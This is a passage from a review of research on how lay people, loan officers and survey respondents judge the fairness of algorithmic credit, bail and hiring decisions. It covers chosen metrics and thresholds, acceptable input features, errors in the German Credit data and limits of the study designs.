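Participants matched features with metrics 128 times. They chose the flip test most often (31 times), followed by metrics of their own (28) and equal opportunity (20). They chose conditional statistical parity 18 times, and also chose consistency 18 times, which checks whether the model gives an applicant the same answer as the five most similar applicants. The participants' own metrics mostly combined existing ones, for instance by requiring a model to pass both the flip test and equal opportunity. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features.

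No participant chose demographic parity, although it is among the most widely used metrics in fairness research. It compares the raw approval rates of groups, and participants wanted comparisons that took individual circumstances into account.

Participants often chose a metric that matched their complaint about the feature. Six people applied the flip test to the telephone, which is a natural way to check a feature that should make no difference. Nobody used it as the only metric for savings, credit history or the current account. To pass a flip test on savings, a model would have to treat an applicant with nothing in the bank the same as an otherwise identical applicant with thousands.

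One participant instead applied equal opportunity to all three of those financial features. Under this criterion, a lender can approve people with savings more often overall, as long as applicants who would repay have similar chances of approval whatever their savings. So a person can want credit history checked for fairness without wanting lenders to ignore it.

The thresholds were strict on average:

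| Feature and metric | Average unfairness accepted |
|---|---|
| Age, flip test | 6.00% |
| Telephone, flip test | 4.75% |
| Dependents, conditional statistical parity | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker, equalised odds | 3.20% |

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal approval rates among good risks and, separately, among bad ones. Luo and colleagues compare these figures with the 10-point gap or 80% ratio that auditors usually allow and conclude that lay people demand more. That is probably right, but the comparison is loose. A threshold of 4.75% on the telephone flip test allows fewer than one decision in twenty to change when the telephone entry changes. The auditors' 10-point gap is a difference between the approval rates of two groups, and one measure can't be converted into the other. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds may not be comparable across metrics.

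The averages also come from very few people. The telephone average is based on six participants, whose answers ranged from 0% to 10%, and the dependents average on three. One participant accepted 40% for loan purpose, foreign worker status and gender. Another set 5% for seven features and 20% for the current account, presumably because a lender has more justification for treating people differently based on their current account.

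Nine participants said the metrics and terms took a lot of time and effort to understand. The researchers judged from the think-aloud remarks that everyone had understood them, but did not test this separately. Participants who had just learned about equalised odds may not have had a settled view on whether 3% or 8% is tolerable.

### Letting people write their own criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) used a more open approach than a list of 20 tick boxes. They asked 18 people without AI training to explain in their own words what fairness meant to them, and introduced the standard metrics only afterwards. Participants then used a prototype tool, with help from the researchers, to turn their ideas into 47 measurable criteria, between one and five per person. They averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test at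 the end, which suggests that people can learn these concepts in a single session.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One ready-made metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several ready-made metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model may use features | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used a ready-made metric unchanged, 13 tested unprotected features, one tested age and one tested gender. One participant applied the equal opportunity metric to the job feature, with unskilled workers as the group to protect.

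The 13 criteria came from only six people, so the ratio says little about how common this view is. The paper names only age and gender as protected in that count, so any criteria about foreign worker status presumably fall on the unprotected side. Protected features also appear elsewhere among the 47. One participant, for example, combined the flip test with demographic parity for gender. (This was one of three criteria to pair those two metrics, so demographic parity has some lay support after all.)

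The largest group of criteria, with 18 rules, was procedural. Ten of these rules, from nine people, banned certain features from the model. One participant banned gender, foreign worker status and telephone. Another wanted the bank to consider savings and salary but not gender, telephone or loan purpose. Other participants accepted a feature as long as it had little or no weight.

The audit study's results are harder to interpret because participants had no way to record that they wanted a feature banned. Three of the 26 participants said they wanted particular features removed, including the telephone, and the researchers excluded those remarks from the analysis. Some of the 15 people who ticked "telephone" may have wanted the bank to stop using it, but settled for testing it because that was the task. A bank that took their complaint seriously might remove the feature without auditing it.

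### The same feature as a source of bias and a basis for comparison

In the 2025 study *EARN Fairness*, however, Luo and colleagues let 18 participants, aged 18 to 47, test a similar model for bias only on the three usual features. Participants could use job, savings, time in employment and credit history only as features to hold constant.

Seven participants ranked conditional statistical parity first, more than chose any other metric, and 15 ranked it in their top three. One explained that managers should be compared with other managers, because mixing people with different jobs would introduce another kind of discrimination. The researchers then split the participants into three teams and asked each to agree on how to measure fairness. All three teams chose a combination that included conditional statistical parity and at least one check for fairness to individuals.

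The tool in the 2026 audit study offered the same four features for like-for-like comparisons, but participants could also test those features for bias. Fifteen of the 26 participants put at least one of the four on their lists.

The choice of role can change whether a model is judged fair. Suppose a model approves 90% of managers and 60% of unskilled workers, and treats men and women identically within each job. Half of the male applicants and a fifth of the female applicants are managers.

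| Comparison | Approval rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women in the same job | Equal | 0 points |
| All men and all women | 75% and 66% | 9 points |
| Managers and unskilled workers | 90% and 60% | 30 points |

The model is perfectly fair to women if job is a legitimate feature, but if job is itself suspect, the model has a 30-point gap, and holding job constant has also hidden the 9-point difference between men and women. One participant in the 2025 study raised this problem about age, arguing that age can affect credit history and employment, so it is unfair to compare younger and older people as if these features were independent of age.

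People who use a feature in both ways can be consistent. An auditor can reasonably compare women and men in the same job to check for bias against women, but has to compare jobs to check for bias against unskilled workers. Someone can also accept that job affects income, and therefore the chance of repayment, while objecting to a model that turns away unskilled workers who would have repaid. This position matches the equal-opportunity criterion applied to unskilled workers.

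Participants also treated loan duration as both a possible source of bias and a condition for comparing groups. Six people in the audit study listed it as a possible source, and one of the 18 people in the follow-up compared foreign and other workers only among bad risks whose loans ran for up to 24 months.

People disagreed about loan purpose. One participant in the audit study said that nobody could prejudge whether one purpose was better than another. In Luo and colleagues' follow-up, someone said that if two applicants were otherwise identical, one who wanted a business loan should take priority over one who wanted a television. No metric can satisfy both people, so an auditor who asks the public for a list of features also has to ask what each person wants done with those features.

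Participants in the 2025 study were enthusiastic about like-for-like comparison, but this is weaker evidence that people accept job as a proper ground for lending, because the researchers had picked the four legitimate features in advance. Participants could reject the metric, but they could not challenge the inclusion of job or propose a different feature to hold constant.

### Loan applicants, loan officers and data scientists

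Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, studied people's judgments without giving them a list of metrics. They began with online workshops for 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan who had all applied for loans. The groups discussed four invented applications. Two had very similar details, but one was accepted and the other rejected, so that the researchers could see how participants responded to an apparently unfair refusal.

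Participants looked at income, loan amount and employment to judge whether the applicant could afford the loan. They often studied the postcode, the purpose of the loan, residence status and date of birth too. One participant described unfairness as being stereotyped because of the community a person's postcode suggested. This is a proxy argument, unlike most of the objections to the telephone, and indirect discrimination law might support it.

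The researchers then built a tool and tested it with 388 people online. Participants had 20 minutes to explore a model's decisions on 300 applications. The model was built from 1,000 real loan decisions supplied by a financial company, so this study does not depend on the German Credit data. When asked afterwards how they had judged fairness, 26% of participants mentioned affordability, 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness.

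Click records show that participants sorted and filtered applications by age, gender and nationality, as well as by income, loan purpose and loan type. These records are weak evidence of what people consider unfair. Someone may filter by loan purpose because they think it should count, because they think it shouldn't, or out of curiosity.

The model approved foreign applicants at 0.72 times the rate of citizens, compared with 0.85 in the company's own decisions, yet many participants reported that they could not find any systematic errors. Looking at a wide range of features did not guarantee that people would notice a large gap on one that auditors commonly check. Auditors who relied on browsing alone could easily miss the gap, but they would find it at once by comparing approval rates.

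These 388 people were also not typical members of the public. About 77% had programming experience, were familiar with AI, machine learning or statistics, or both. Two-thirds were men and 89% came from Europe. Their answers are some evidence about people who are not fairness specialists, but many of them would not count as lay stakeholders in the stricter sense that the later studies used.

Professionals also disagree about fairness. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible AI*, worked with loan officers and data scientists to find out what each group needed from a tool for investigating fairness. According to Luo and colleagues, the data scientists preferred group fairness, while the lending experts focused mainly on individuals. The loan officers' requirements included comparing similar applicants and seeing how the values of any feature they selected, such as job,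 related to loan decisions.

On metrics, loan officers seem closer to the lay participants than to data scientists. Perhaps people who deal with loans one at a time, as officers or applicants, naturally ask whether two similar applicants got the same answer. Data scientists see thousands of decisions together, so they have good reason to look for patterns across groups. But this doesn't establish that loan officers share the lay objections to telephones or loan purpose, because someone can want to see how an applicant's job affects decisions and still think that it should.

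### How the study designs shaped the results

The German Credit list contains only two legally protected features, gender and age, so anyone who wanted to test more than two had to choose some unprotected ones, as 24 of the 26 participants in the 2026 audit study did. If they had ticked boxes at random, about 85% of their choices would have been unprotected features, because 17 of the 20 options were. The actual share was 61%. The length of the lists is therefore weak evidence about whether people reject the legal categories. Participants' choices among the unprotected features are more informative. Fifteen people picked the telephone, three picked savings and nobody picked the loan amount.

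Confusion about the law probably does not explain these choices. Participants could read what protected features were, and one of the dashboard's diagrams marked them in orange, so people who added the telephone could have learned that it was not on the legal list.

The data did not include race, religion or disability. Foreign worker status was the closest substitute for race. The original file combines sex and marital status in one column, and the researchers extracted only gender, so participants could not choose marital status either, although US credit law protects it. If the data had included more protected attributes, participants might have chosen those more often and telephones and addresses less often.

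Luo and colleagues compare the features and metrics their participants chose with those that experts use in published research, but no AI experts did the same task. A researcher testing a new method for reducing bias may use gender alone because earlier papers did, and because one feature is enough to show that the method works. Given the same 20 boxes and two hours to think, that researcher might also tick six. The comparison is a fair description of current practice, but it cannot show whether the two groups chose differently because of their values or because of their tasks.

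Excluding the four people who reasoned about affordability also raises the headline result. They picked out unprotected features, such as the loan amount and the current account, as information that the bank ought to use, so it would have been wrong to count them as suspicious of those features. But leaving them out of the total makes suspicion of unprotected features look more widespread than it was among the people recruited. The figure is 96% (25 of 26) without them and 83% (25 of 30) with them. Affordability was also the most common criterion in the online study by Nakao and colleagues, so this view of fairness is not rare.

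The samples were small, and most participants were young and educated. Of the 26 participants in the audit study, 18 were in their twenties or had just turned 30, only one was over 50, and all but one had a degree. The average age was 28 in the 2025 study and 31 in the follow-up. Luo and colleagues defend the age profile by pointing out that young adults apply for a lot of loans, which is reasonable for credit. But the studies included hardly any retired people, or people who left school early and might have more to say about a model that marks down unskilled work.

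Only three of the 26 participants were British, although the sessions took place in the UK. This may help explain why foreign worker status tied with gender as the feature chosen most often. One participant mentioned living in a foreign country and knowing nothing about its loan system. In the follow-up, five of the 18 participants drew on their own experiences of disadvantage when thinking about bias, and one said that a lender had turned them down for being an immigrant. Participants' first-hand experience is a good reason to consult them, but it makes the totals a poor guide to how often the wider population would choose each feature.

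The studies do not independently confirm one another. Nakao and Stumpf co-wrote all of them, and the three led by Luo used the same dataset, the same type of model and similar recruitment methods. Another team using a different list of features might well get a different ranking.

### Errors in the German Credit data

The three studies led by Luo also used data that contained mistakes. Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, compared the public file with older German documentation and published corrected codes in 2019. The errors affect three of the five features that participants in the audit study chose most often.

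| Feature | Usual reading of the 1,000 records | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker | 963 yes, 37 no | 37 yes, 963 no |
| Dependents | 845 people with one, 155 with two | 845 with none to two, 155 with three or more |
| Gender | 310 women, 690 men | The 310 include single men as well as women who are or have been married; 92 single women are among the 690 |

People's objections to using gender or foreign worker status in a credit decision don't depend on these numbers. But the error about dependents affected at least one participant's reasoning. This participant saw on the dashboard that most applicants had one dependent and a few had two, and concluded that all of them had dependents. The participant argued that a bank should not reject people for this, since everyone has a family. Under the corrected codes, many of the applicants may have had no dependents.

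In the follow-up, some participants wanted to protect people with more than two dependents. The data contains 155 such applicants, but the usual decoding mislabels them, so the group appears to be empty. Luo and colleagues generated artificial records when a group was missing, so they presumably tested this criterion on those instead of on real applicants.

For foreign workers, the mistake swaps the two groups, which reverses the direction of any gap in approval rates but leaves its size unchanged. The size is unreliable anyway, because the smaller group has only 37 of the 1,000 people. A test set of 200 would contain about seven of them, so a single decision would change their approval rate by around 14 percentage points. Participants set an average threshold of 3.2% for this feature, a gap far too small for such data to measure.

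The gender results cannot be corrected. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can tell from the file which of the 310 applicants with that code were women. Participants who compared the model's approval rates for "men" and "women" were therefore comparing two mixed groups. Their views on whether a lender should treat men and women equally still stand, but they could not tell from the approval gaps whether this model treated them equally.

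## Surveys and experiments on which inputs people accept

Only a few dozen people took part in the credit audits, and most of them were young graduates. In larger surveys, hundreds of people at a time have answered a simpler question about whether it is fair for a court or a company to use a particular piece of information in a particular decision. Because that question is about procedure, the answers can't show which features people want audited, but they can show whether people also object to features outside the legal list. The surveys also test people's reasons on much larger samples.

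### Ten inputs to a bail decision

In autumn 2017, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2018). Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. They then saw one input at a time, with a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire, such as "What were your usual grades in high school?" For each input, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that using this information was fair.

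A survey firm supplied 380 participants who roughly matched the US population on gender, education and politics. The other 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for pay. The researchers considered the MTurk answers higher in quality and reported them in detail.

| Input | Mean rating (1–7) | Unfair (1–3) | Fair (5–7) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
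| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Stability of work and housing | 4.49 | 29% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 51% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 64% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% | 26% | 0.27 |
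| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% | 23% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 71% | 21% | 0.29 |

The last column measures how far respondents agreed with one another. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares who answered unfair, neutral and fair, it equals

$$1+\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when respondents split evenly three ways.

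For each of five of the ten inputs, more than half of the MTurk workers said that using it was unfair, though the majority was slim for attitudes to crime. None of the five is a protected attribute. The only inputs that nearly everyone accepted were the current charges and the defendant's own criminal record, which a judge would consider anyway. On each of the other eight, at least a fifth of respondents disagreed with the majority.

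The survey firm's respondents ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed with one another less. They were also more likely to call an input fair, so the finding that most people reject half the inputs might not hold in a sample closer to the general population.

### The same information in lending and car insurance

For credit, the best survey is by Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* The polling company YouGov put her questions to a nationally representative sample of 1,095 US adults in February 2019. Each respondent rated 16 types of information that a lender might use to predict late repayment, and 16 that a car insurer might use to predict claims. The scale ran from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair), with 3 as neutral. Ten types appeared on both lists, and Kiviat gives these averages:

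| Information | Lending | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report or score | 3.82 | 2.76 |
| Income | 3.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of addresses in five years | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| Speeding tickets | 2.75 | 3.98 |
| Zip code | 2.37 | 2.58 |
| Social media activity | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Sex | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Websites visited | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.86 | 1.77 |

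US law forbids lenders to use race or sex, but none of the lists of protected attributes include browsing history or groceries. Respondents disliked all four inputs about equally. For car insurance, they rated groceries and browsing history slightly lower than race. People's objections therefore extend beyond the attributes that the law protects.

Whether people accept an input depends heavily on the decision it is used for. Three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for insurers to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought it fair for lenders. For credit scores, 68% accepted their use by lenders and 36% by insurers. An auditor therefore can't apply one industry's list of suspect features to another.

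Of the inputs that appeared only on the lending list, respondents rated a record of paying rent on time highest (3.97), and smoking (2.33) and college major (2.12) much lower. The survey did not cover telephones, loan purpose, loan duration or occupation. Its closest match to a disputed German Credit feature was the number of recent addresses, which resembles time at the present address. 36% of respondents considered it fair for lenders to use this number, and 37% considered it unfair.

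### Eight properties and how well they predict the verdict

To find out why people reject an input, the bail researchers drew up eight properties from law, philosophy and earlier work on discrimination. Respondents rated, again from 1 to 7, how fair each input was and how far each property applied to it. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict from the property ratings whether a person called an input fair.

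| Property | Statement that respondents rated | Change in odds of "fair" per point |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | The feature can cause someone to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | It is possible to assess the information reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volitionality | A person can change the feature by choice | × 1.18 |
| Result of group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause the feature | × 1.03 (not significant) |
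| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
| Disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Written out, with $r_1$ to $r_8$ as one person's eight ratings of an input, the model is

$$\frac{P(\text{fair})}{1-P(\text{fair})}=C\times 2.47^{\,r_1}\times 1.29^{\,r_2}\times\dots\times 0.84^{\,r_8},$$

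where $C$ varies between respondents. Suppose two otherwise identical people rate the relevance of school grades at 3 and 5. The second person's odds of calling grades fair are $2.47^2$, or about 6.1, times the first's. If the first has a one-in-three chance of accepting grades, the second has a three-in-four chance.

A similar model, trained on half of the answers and tested on the other half, predicted 88% of the MTurk workers' verdicts and 87% of the other respondents'. Always guessing "fair" (counting neutral answers as fair) would have been right for about 57% of the MTurk verdicts. The model's mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the scale: it was wrong on 36% of the cases that people rated 3, but only 1% of those they rated 7.

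Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that one formula works for most people, so respondents seem to reason about fairness in the same way but differ over the properties of the inputs. Respondents disagreed most about causes. For the two properties concerning protected groups, agreement stayed below 0.2 on every input. The researchers suggest that better data could settle some of these disputes and the disagreements about fairness that result from them.

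That depends on the ratings being judgments of fact. Whether drug use can cause someone to miss a court date is a factual question, but asking whether it is "relevant" to bail is close to asking whether a judge should consider it. A respondent who dislikes the question about school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason. The researchers had a separate group rate the properties without mentioning fairness, and the overall pattern hardly changed. So the fairness question did not distort the ratings much, but people may still have privately decided what was fair before rating anything.

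### Relevance, accuracy and evidence of prediction

Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, addressed the ambiguity of "relevant". The thesis reports joint work with James Wright, based on several surveys of 2,157 MTurk workers in total. The main survey repeated the bail design with 485 people and extended it to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Each person answered questions about one of the six domains.

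The bail results broadly held up. Respondents again agreed strongly only about current charges and criminal history, and the eight properties predicted 82.6% of their verdicts on bail inputs, excluding neutral answers, compared with 90.5% in the original study. For loans the figure was 87.6%. Models trained on the other domains still predicted loan verdicts correctly 86.4% of the time on average, so people judging a hospital or a welfare office seem to weigh these properties much as people judging a bank do. This is compatible with the large differences Kiviat found between markets, because people applying the same test of relevance reach different answers about speeding tickets when the decision changes.

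Relevance alone often predicted verdicts as well as all eight properties together. Albach suspected that some respondents had read "relevant" as another word for "fair", and ran two more surveys to check. In one, 585 people rated whether using the feature would make decisions more accurate, instead of whether it was relevant. The eight properties together now predicted verdicts less well in every domain except hospital care, which suggests that the suspicion was partly right. But in most domains, accuracy still predicted verdicts better than the other seven properties combined. In the other survey, 592 people rated neither relevance nor accuracy, and the remaining properties could not make up for the lost predictive power. Albach concludes that people judge a feature mainly by whether it makes decisions more accurate.

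The survey measured people's beliefs about accuracy without giving them any evidence. Kiviat assured her respondents that the company had done statistical analysis and that every type of information on the list helped to predict repayment or claims. Average ratings for lending still ranged from 1.86 to 3.97.

Respondents' written explanations help show why the assurance had limited effect. A few accepted it, and one wrote that insurers may fairly consider how often someone moves house if it correlates with accidents. Far more looked for a reason that made sense to them. They reasoned, for example, that someone who pays the television bill late will probably pay a loan late too, because the situations are alike. When the situations were less alike, respondents who approved of an input tended to appeal to character, arguing that people who move a lot are unstable and so won't repay. Others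 denied that any correlation existed.

Graphs had a similarly mixed effect. *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019) showed 90 US MTurk workers graphs of how 11 predictors related to reoffending. Nine graphs came from the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The researchers made up the other two, partly to check that participants were paying attention. These showed a clear tendency for left-handed and taller defendants to reoffend more. Participants voted on whether to keep each predictor or remove it as a likely source of unwanted bias, either alone or in groups of three that discussed their votes.

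| Predictor | Result of the vote |
|---|---|
| Number of earlier charges | 93% voted to keep it |
| Age | 87% voted to keep it |
| Race | Majority for removal, but only among people working in groups |
| Height | Majority for removal in every set-up |
| Dominant hand | 13% voted to keep it |

A visible trend was therefore not enough to make handedness acceptable. But it did influence some participants' judgments about race. One wrote, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie." The chart could mislead, however, because each graph showed only one predictor. A viewer could not tell whether a difference between racial groups would remain among defendants with the same number of earlier charges.

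People care about accuracy, but they seem to judge it largely by whether they can think of a plausible link between the feature and the outcome. This would explain why a lender that defends a feature by saying "our data show that it works" may persuade few of its critics. We can't tell from Kiviat's survey how much such assurances help, because she gave every respondent the same one. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to give the assurance to only a random half of respondents.

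In an earlier survey, as Albach describes it, the bail researchers asked people to judge features on the assumption that those features increased accuracy. In a later summary of their work, the researchers say that a feature seems fairer when it improves predictions.

### Control over the feature

Many people think it fair to hold others responsible for their choices but not for their circumstances. Philosophers call this view luck egalitarianism, and it could explain objections to features such as height or a parent's criminal record. In the bail survey, people were more likely to accept inputs they thought a person could change, but relevance had a much larger effect.

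Other results don't fit this explanation well. Kiviat's respondents put grocery purchases and website visits at the bottom with race and sex, even though people choose what they buy and which sites they visit. In van Berkel's study, 87% of voters wanted to keep age as an input, although nobody chooses their age.

The graphs shown to respondents may partly explain the result for age. For *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues asked 329 Americans in December 2021 about eight inputs from the same Florida records. These respondents saw no graphs and considered age unfair for bail decisions. The two studies also used different question wording, so the graphs are only one possible cause. But in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (2021), van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues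 found that the choice of visualisation significantly changed how fair predictors seemed to 80 online participants.

The explanations that Kiviat collected also involved control, though less directly. When people called an input unfair, they most often complained that it lumped together cases that deserved different treatment. For example, a person may have had four addresses because of evictions or because of promotions. Medical bills can damage a credit score, and an ex-spouse can hold up a childcare payment. One respondent said in defense of people who drive at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

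This objection is about why a person has a particular value for a feature, so a general rating of whether people can change the feature will miss it. People can usually choose to move house, so "number of addresses" would score well on volitionality, even though the respondent may be thinking of tenants whose rent has doubled. To test the idea properly, a survey would have to keep the feature constant and vary the reason, such as by comparing an applicant who moved three times for work with one who moved three times after evictions. Neither Kiviat nor the bail researchers did this.

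The complaint also helps explain why a predictive feature can seem unfair. A lender cares whether people with many addresses default more often on average, but a borrower who moved for a better job may object to being grouped with people who ran away from their debts. Kiviat argues that her respondents objected to averages that mixed people they saw as morally different, not to group averages as such. They were much less troubled by data on hard braking, since they could think of fewer innocent reasons for it.

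### Suspicion of a proxy

In the bail survey, neither of the two group-related properties had a significant effect on people's verdicts. They should have predicted those verdicts if people reject neighbourhood or education mainly because these can stand in for race. The estimates were fairly precise. For the statement that membership of a protected group can cause the feature, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio per point was 0.96 to 1.09.

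That is good evidence that proxy concerns added little once the model had taken account of the other ratings, but weaker evidence that people do not care about proxies. Someone may call a neighbourhood's crime rate irrelevant because they think it reflects race, and the relevance rating would then account for the whole objection in the model. Albach's surveys hint at this, since ratings of whether a feature would harm protected groups gained weight in a few domains when the relevance statement was removed. Also, none of the ten bail inputs was itself race or sex, so respondents had no clear case to compare with the doubtful ones.

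Kiviat's respondents sometimes mentioned harm to minorities or the poor, but less often than they complained about mixed categories. Her scenarios did not include information about who would end up paying more, a gap she acknowledges, so respondents had little basis for objecting to a racial disparity.

People do react to a disparity when the question mentions it. *Dimensions of Diversity* reports, from earlier surveys, that features seem less fair when they increase demographic disparities in predictions. So people may readily accept the proxy argument but seldom think of it themselves. A survey on occupation or postcode could give quite different results depending on whether it first mentions that the feature lowers one ethnic group's approval rate.

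### Privacy

Privacy had the weakest significant effect in the bail survey. Moving from 1 to 7 on "this information is private" lowered the odds of a "fair" rating by about a quarter, while the same move on relevance multiplied them by more than 200.

Kiviat's questions about driving data offer a neater test. An insurer can fit a device to a car to record how hard the driver brakes, where they go or when they drive, and the device and the intrusion are much the same in each case. Half of respondents accepted the use of braking data, but only about 30% accepted the use of location or time of day. General unease about monitoring cannot explain that gap, although people may well consider a record of their journeys more private than a record of their braking.

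Objections based on privacy and on irrelevance would both predict low ratings for groceries and browsing history, and the survey cannot distinguish the two. It collected written explanations only about past addresses, credit scores, two kinds of driving data and three kinds of bill, not about groceries, websites or race. A researcher could separate the objections by describing the same fact as coming from either a public register or private records and checking whether the ratings differ, as they should if privacy is the problem.

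Kiviat also points out that people can separate privacy from fairness. Someone may not mind others knowing about their divorce but still think it wrong for a lender to charge them more because of it.

### Politics, experience and personal stakes

Respondents' politics shifted their ratings more consistently than any other personal characteristic that *Dimensions of Diversity* examined. On a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, each step to the right added 0.24 points to the average fairness rating, a difference of nearly one point out of seven between the extremes. The effect was largest for juvenile offences. Liberals and conservatives nevertheless ranked the eight inputs in almost the same order. A left-leaning panel would probably object to more features than a right-leaning one, but both would probably object to the same ones first.

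Experience of the system affected fewer ratings. About 48 of the 329 respondents had attended a bail hearing, and they rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower than the other respondents did. Their views of the other six inputs were not significantly different. Having sat on a jury made no detectable difference. The researchers tested 80 such associations, of which about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the result for bail hearings needs repeating, even though it met a stricter threshold.

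Most demographic differences were small or absent. In Albach's data, respondents' demographics were significantly linked to their fairness judgments for only five of the 56 inputs. But removing white respondents changed which properties mattered most in the hospital survey, and removing men did so in the insurance survey. The 2021 study by van Berkel and colleagues also found effects of gender and education. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a survey in which people who knew more about programming and algorithms considered automated decisions fairer, while people worried about online privacy considered them less fair. Neither result shows which inputs these people would reject.

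Two studies found no evidence that self-interest makes people object to the inputs that count against them. In van Berkel and colleagues' 2019 study, participants' own sex, race and age did not affect their votes on those predictors. In *Dimensions of Diversity*, white respondents were slightly more critical of using juvenile felonies than respondents of colour were, although young people of colour are more likely to have been arrested.

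But these were weak tests, because nobody in either study stood to gain or lose anything. People answering a survey about bail probably don't imagine themselves as the defendant. Self-interest matters more when the stakes are real or at least explicit. *Dimensions of Diversity* summarises a study by Wang and colleagues in which MTurk workers judged an algorithm for awarding an MTurk qualification. Those who received a bad result considered the algorithm less fair. Albach reports that in Pierson's research on course recommendations, women were less willing than men to let an algorithm use gender if it would then recommend fewer science courses to them. The most convincing design would randomly assign good and bad results, then ask about each input separately. Without separate questions, a low rating might reflect disappointment with the result rather than a view about any particular feature.

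The evidence has other limits. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found that 23 came from the US alone and 11 concerned criminal justice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a more recent review, still draws on the 2018 bail survey to explain why people object to particular features. In the two lending surveys, Kiviat collected answers in 2019 and Albach by mid-2020. The credit audits by Luo and colleagues are newer and cover the telephone, loan purpose and loan duration, which both lending surveys left out. However, the sample in their 2026 audit study was about one-fortieth the size of Kiviat's.

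## What job applicants and workers count as unfair

Luo and colleagues audited only credit models, so evidence about hiring has to come from other research. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied what job applicants consider fair, but they have mostly asked about whole selection methods, such as interviews or personality tests, and less often about single pieces of information. Fields also differ in what they mean by "procedural fairness". Starke and colleagues point out that some computer scientists use it to mean only the choice of input features, whereas social scientists usually also consider whether everyone goes through the same process and whether an unwelcome decision can still be changed.

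### Ten rules for a fair selection process

*The Perceived Fairness of Selection Systems* (Gilliland, 1993) proposed that applicants judge a selection process by ten procedural rules. Most US research on the subject still builds on this model. *Applicant Reactions to Hiring Procedures* (Truxillo, Bauer and Garcia, 2017) presents the rules in three groups.

| Group | Rule | What applicants expect |
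|---|---|---|
| Formal characteristics | Job-relatedness | The test seems to measure something the job involves |
| | Opportunity to perform | They can show what they can do before the employer decides |
| | Reconsideration | They can challenge the decision |
| | Consistency | Everyone goes through the same procedure |
| Explanations | Feedback | They get useful information promptly |
| | Selection information | The employer gives reasons for its decision |
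| | Honesty | What the employer tells them is true |
| Personal treatment | Interpersonal effectiveness | Staff are warm and respectful |
| | Two-way communication | They can give their views and have someone consider them |
| | Propriety of questions | Questions are appropriate and free of prejudice |

Sex, race and age play only a small part in this scheme. They matter mainly for the last rule, because asking a woman whether she plans to have children is improper, and for the consistency rule, if the employer treats some groups differently. Someone who objects to any other feature can appeal to several of the remaining rules.

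*In justice we trust*, by Celani, Deutsch-Salamon and Singh, reports that job-relatedness has more research support than any other part of the model. It quotes Gilliland's definition, under which a test is job-related to the extent that it "appears to measure content relevant to the job or appears to be valid". The word "appears" matters because the theory is about what applicants believe. Later researchers distinguished the belief that the test looks like the work (face validity) from the belief that people who do well on it will do well in the job (perceived predictive validity).

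A typing test for a typist should both resemble the job and appear to predict performance. But suppose an employer's data show that programmers who list chess as a hobby perform better. Chess looks nothing like programming, and an applicant who has never heard of the correlation has no reason to believe in it. Listing chess as a hobby therefore isn't job-related by Gilliland's definition, however good the employer's statistics are.

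In a 1994 study that Celani and colleagues cite, the ten rules together explained half of the variation in how fair applicants considered a selection process. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 86 samples that Truxillo and colleagues describe, applicants who thought a process was fair tended to think better of the organisation. Much of this research correlates ratings from the same person, so it shares the problem that Albach found with "relevant" in the bail surveys.

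Experiments avoid some of this difficulty. In *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to a Selection System*, Gilliland varied how job-related the selection procedure was for 260 undergraduates applying for real paid work. Job-relatedness affected how well the successful applicants did the work. It also affected applicants' perceptions, but that effect depended on whether they got the job.

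### From whole tests to items on a CV

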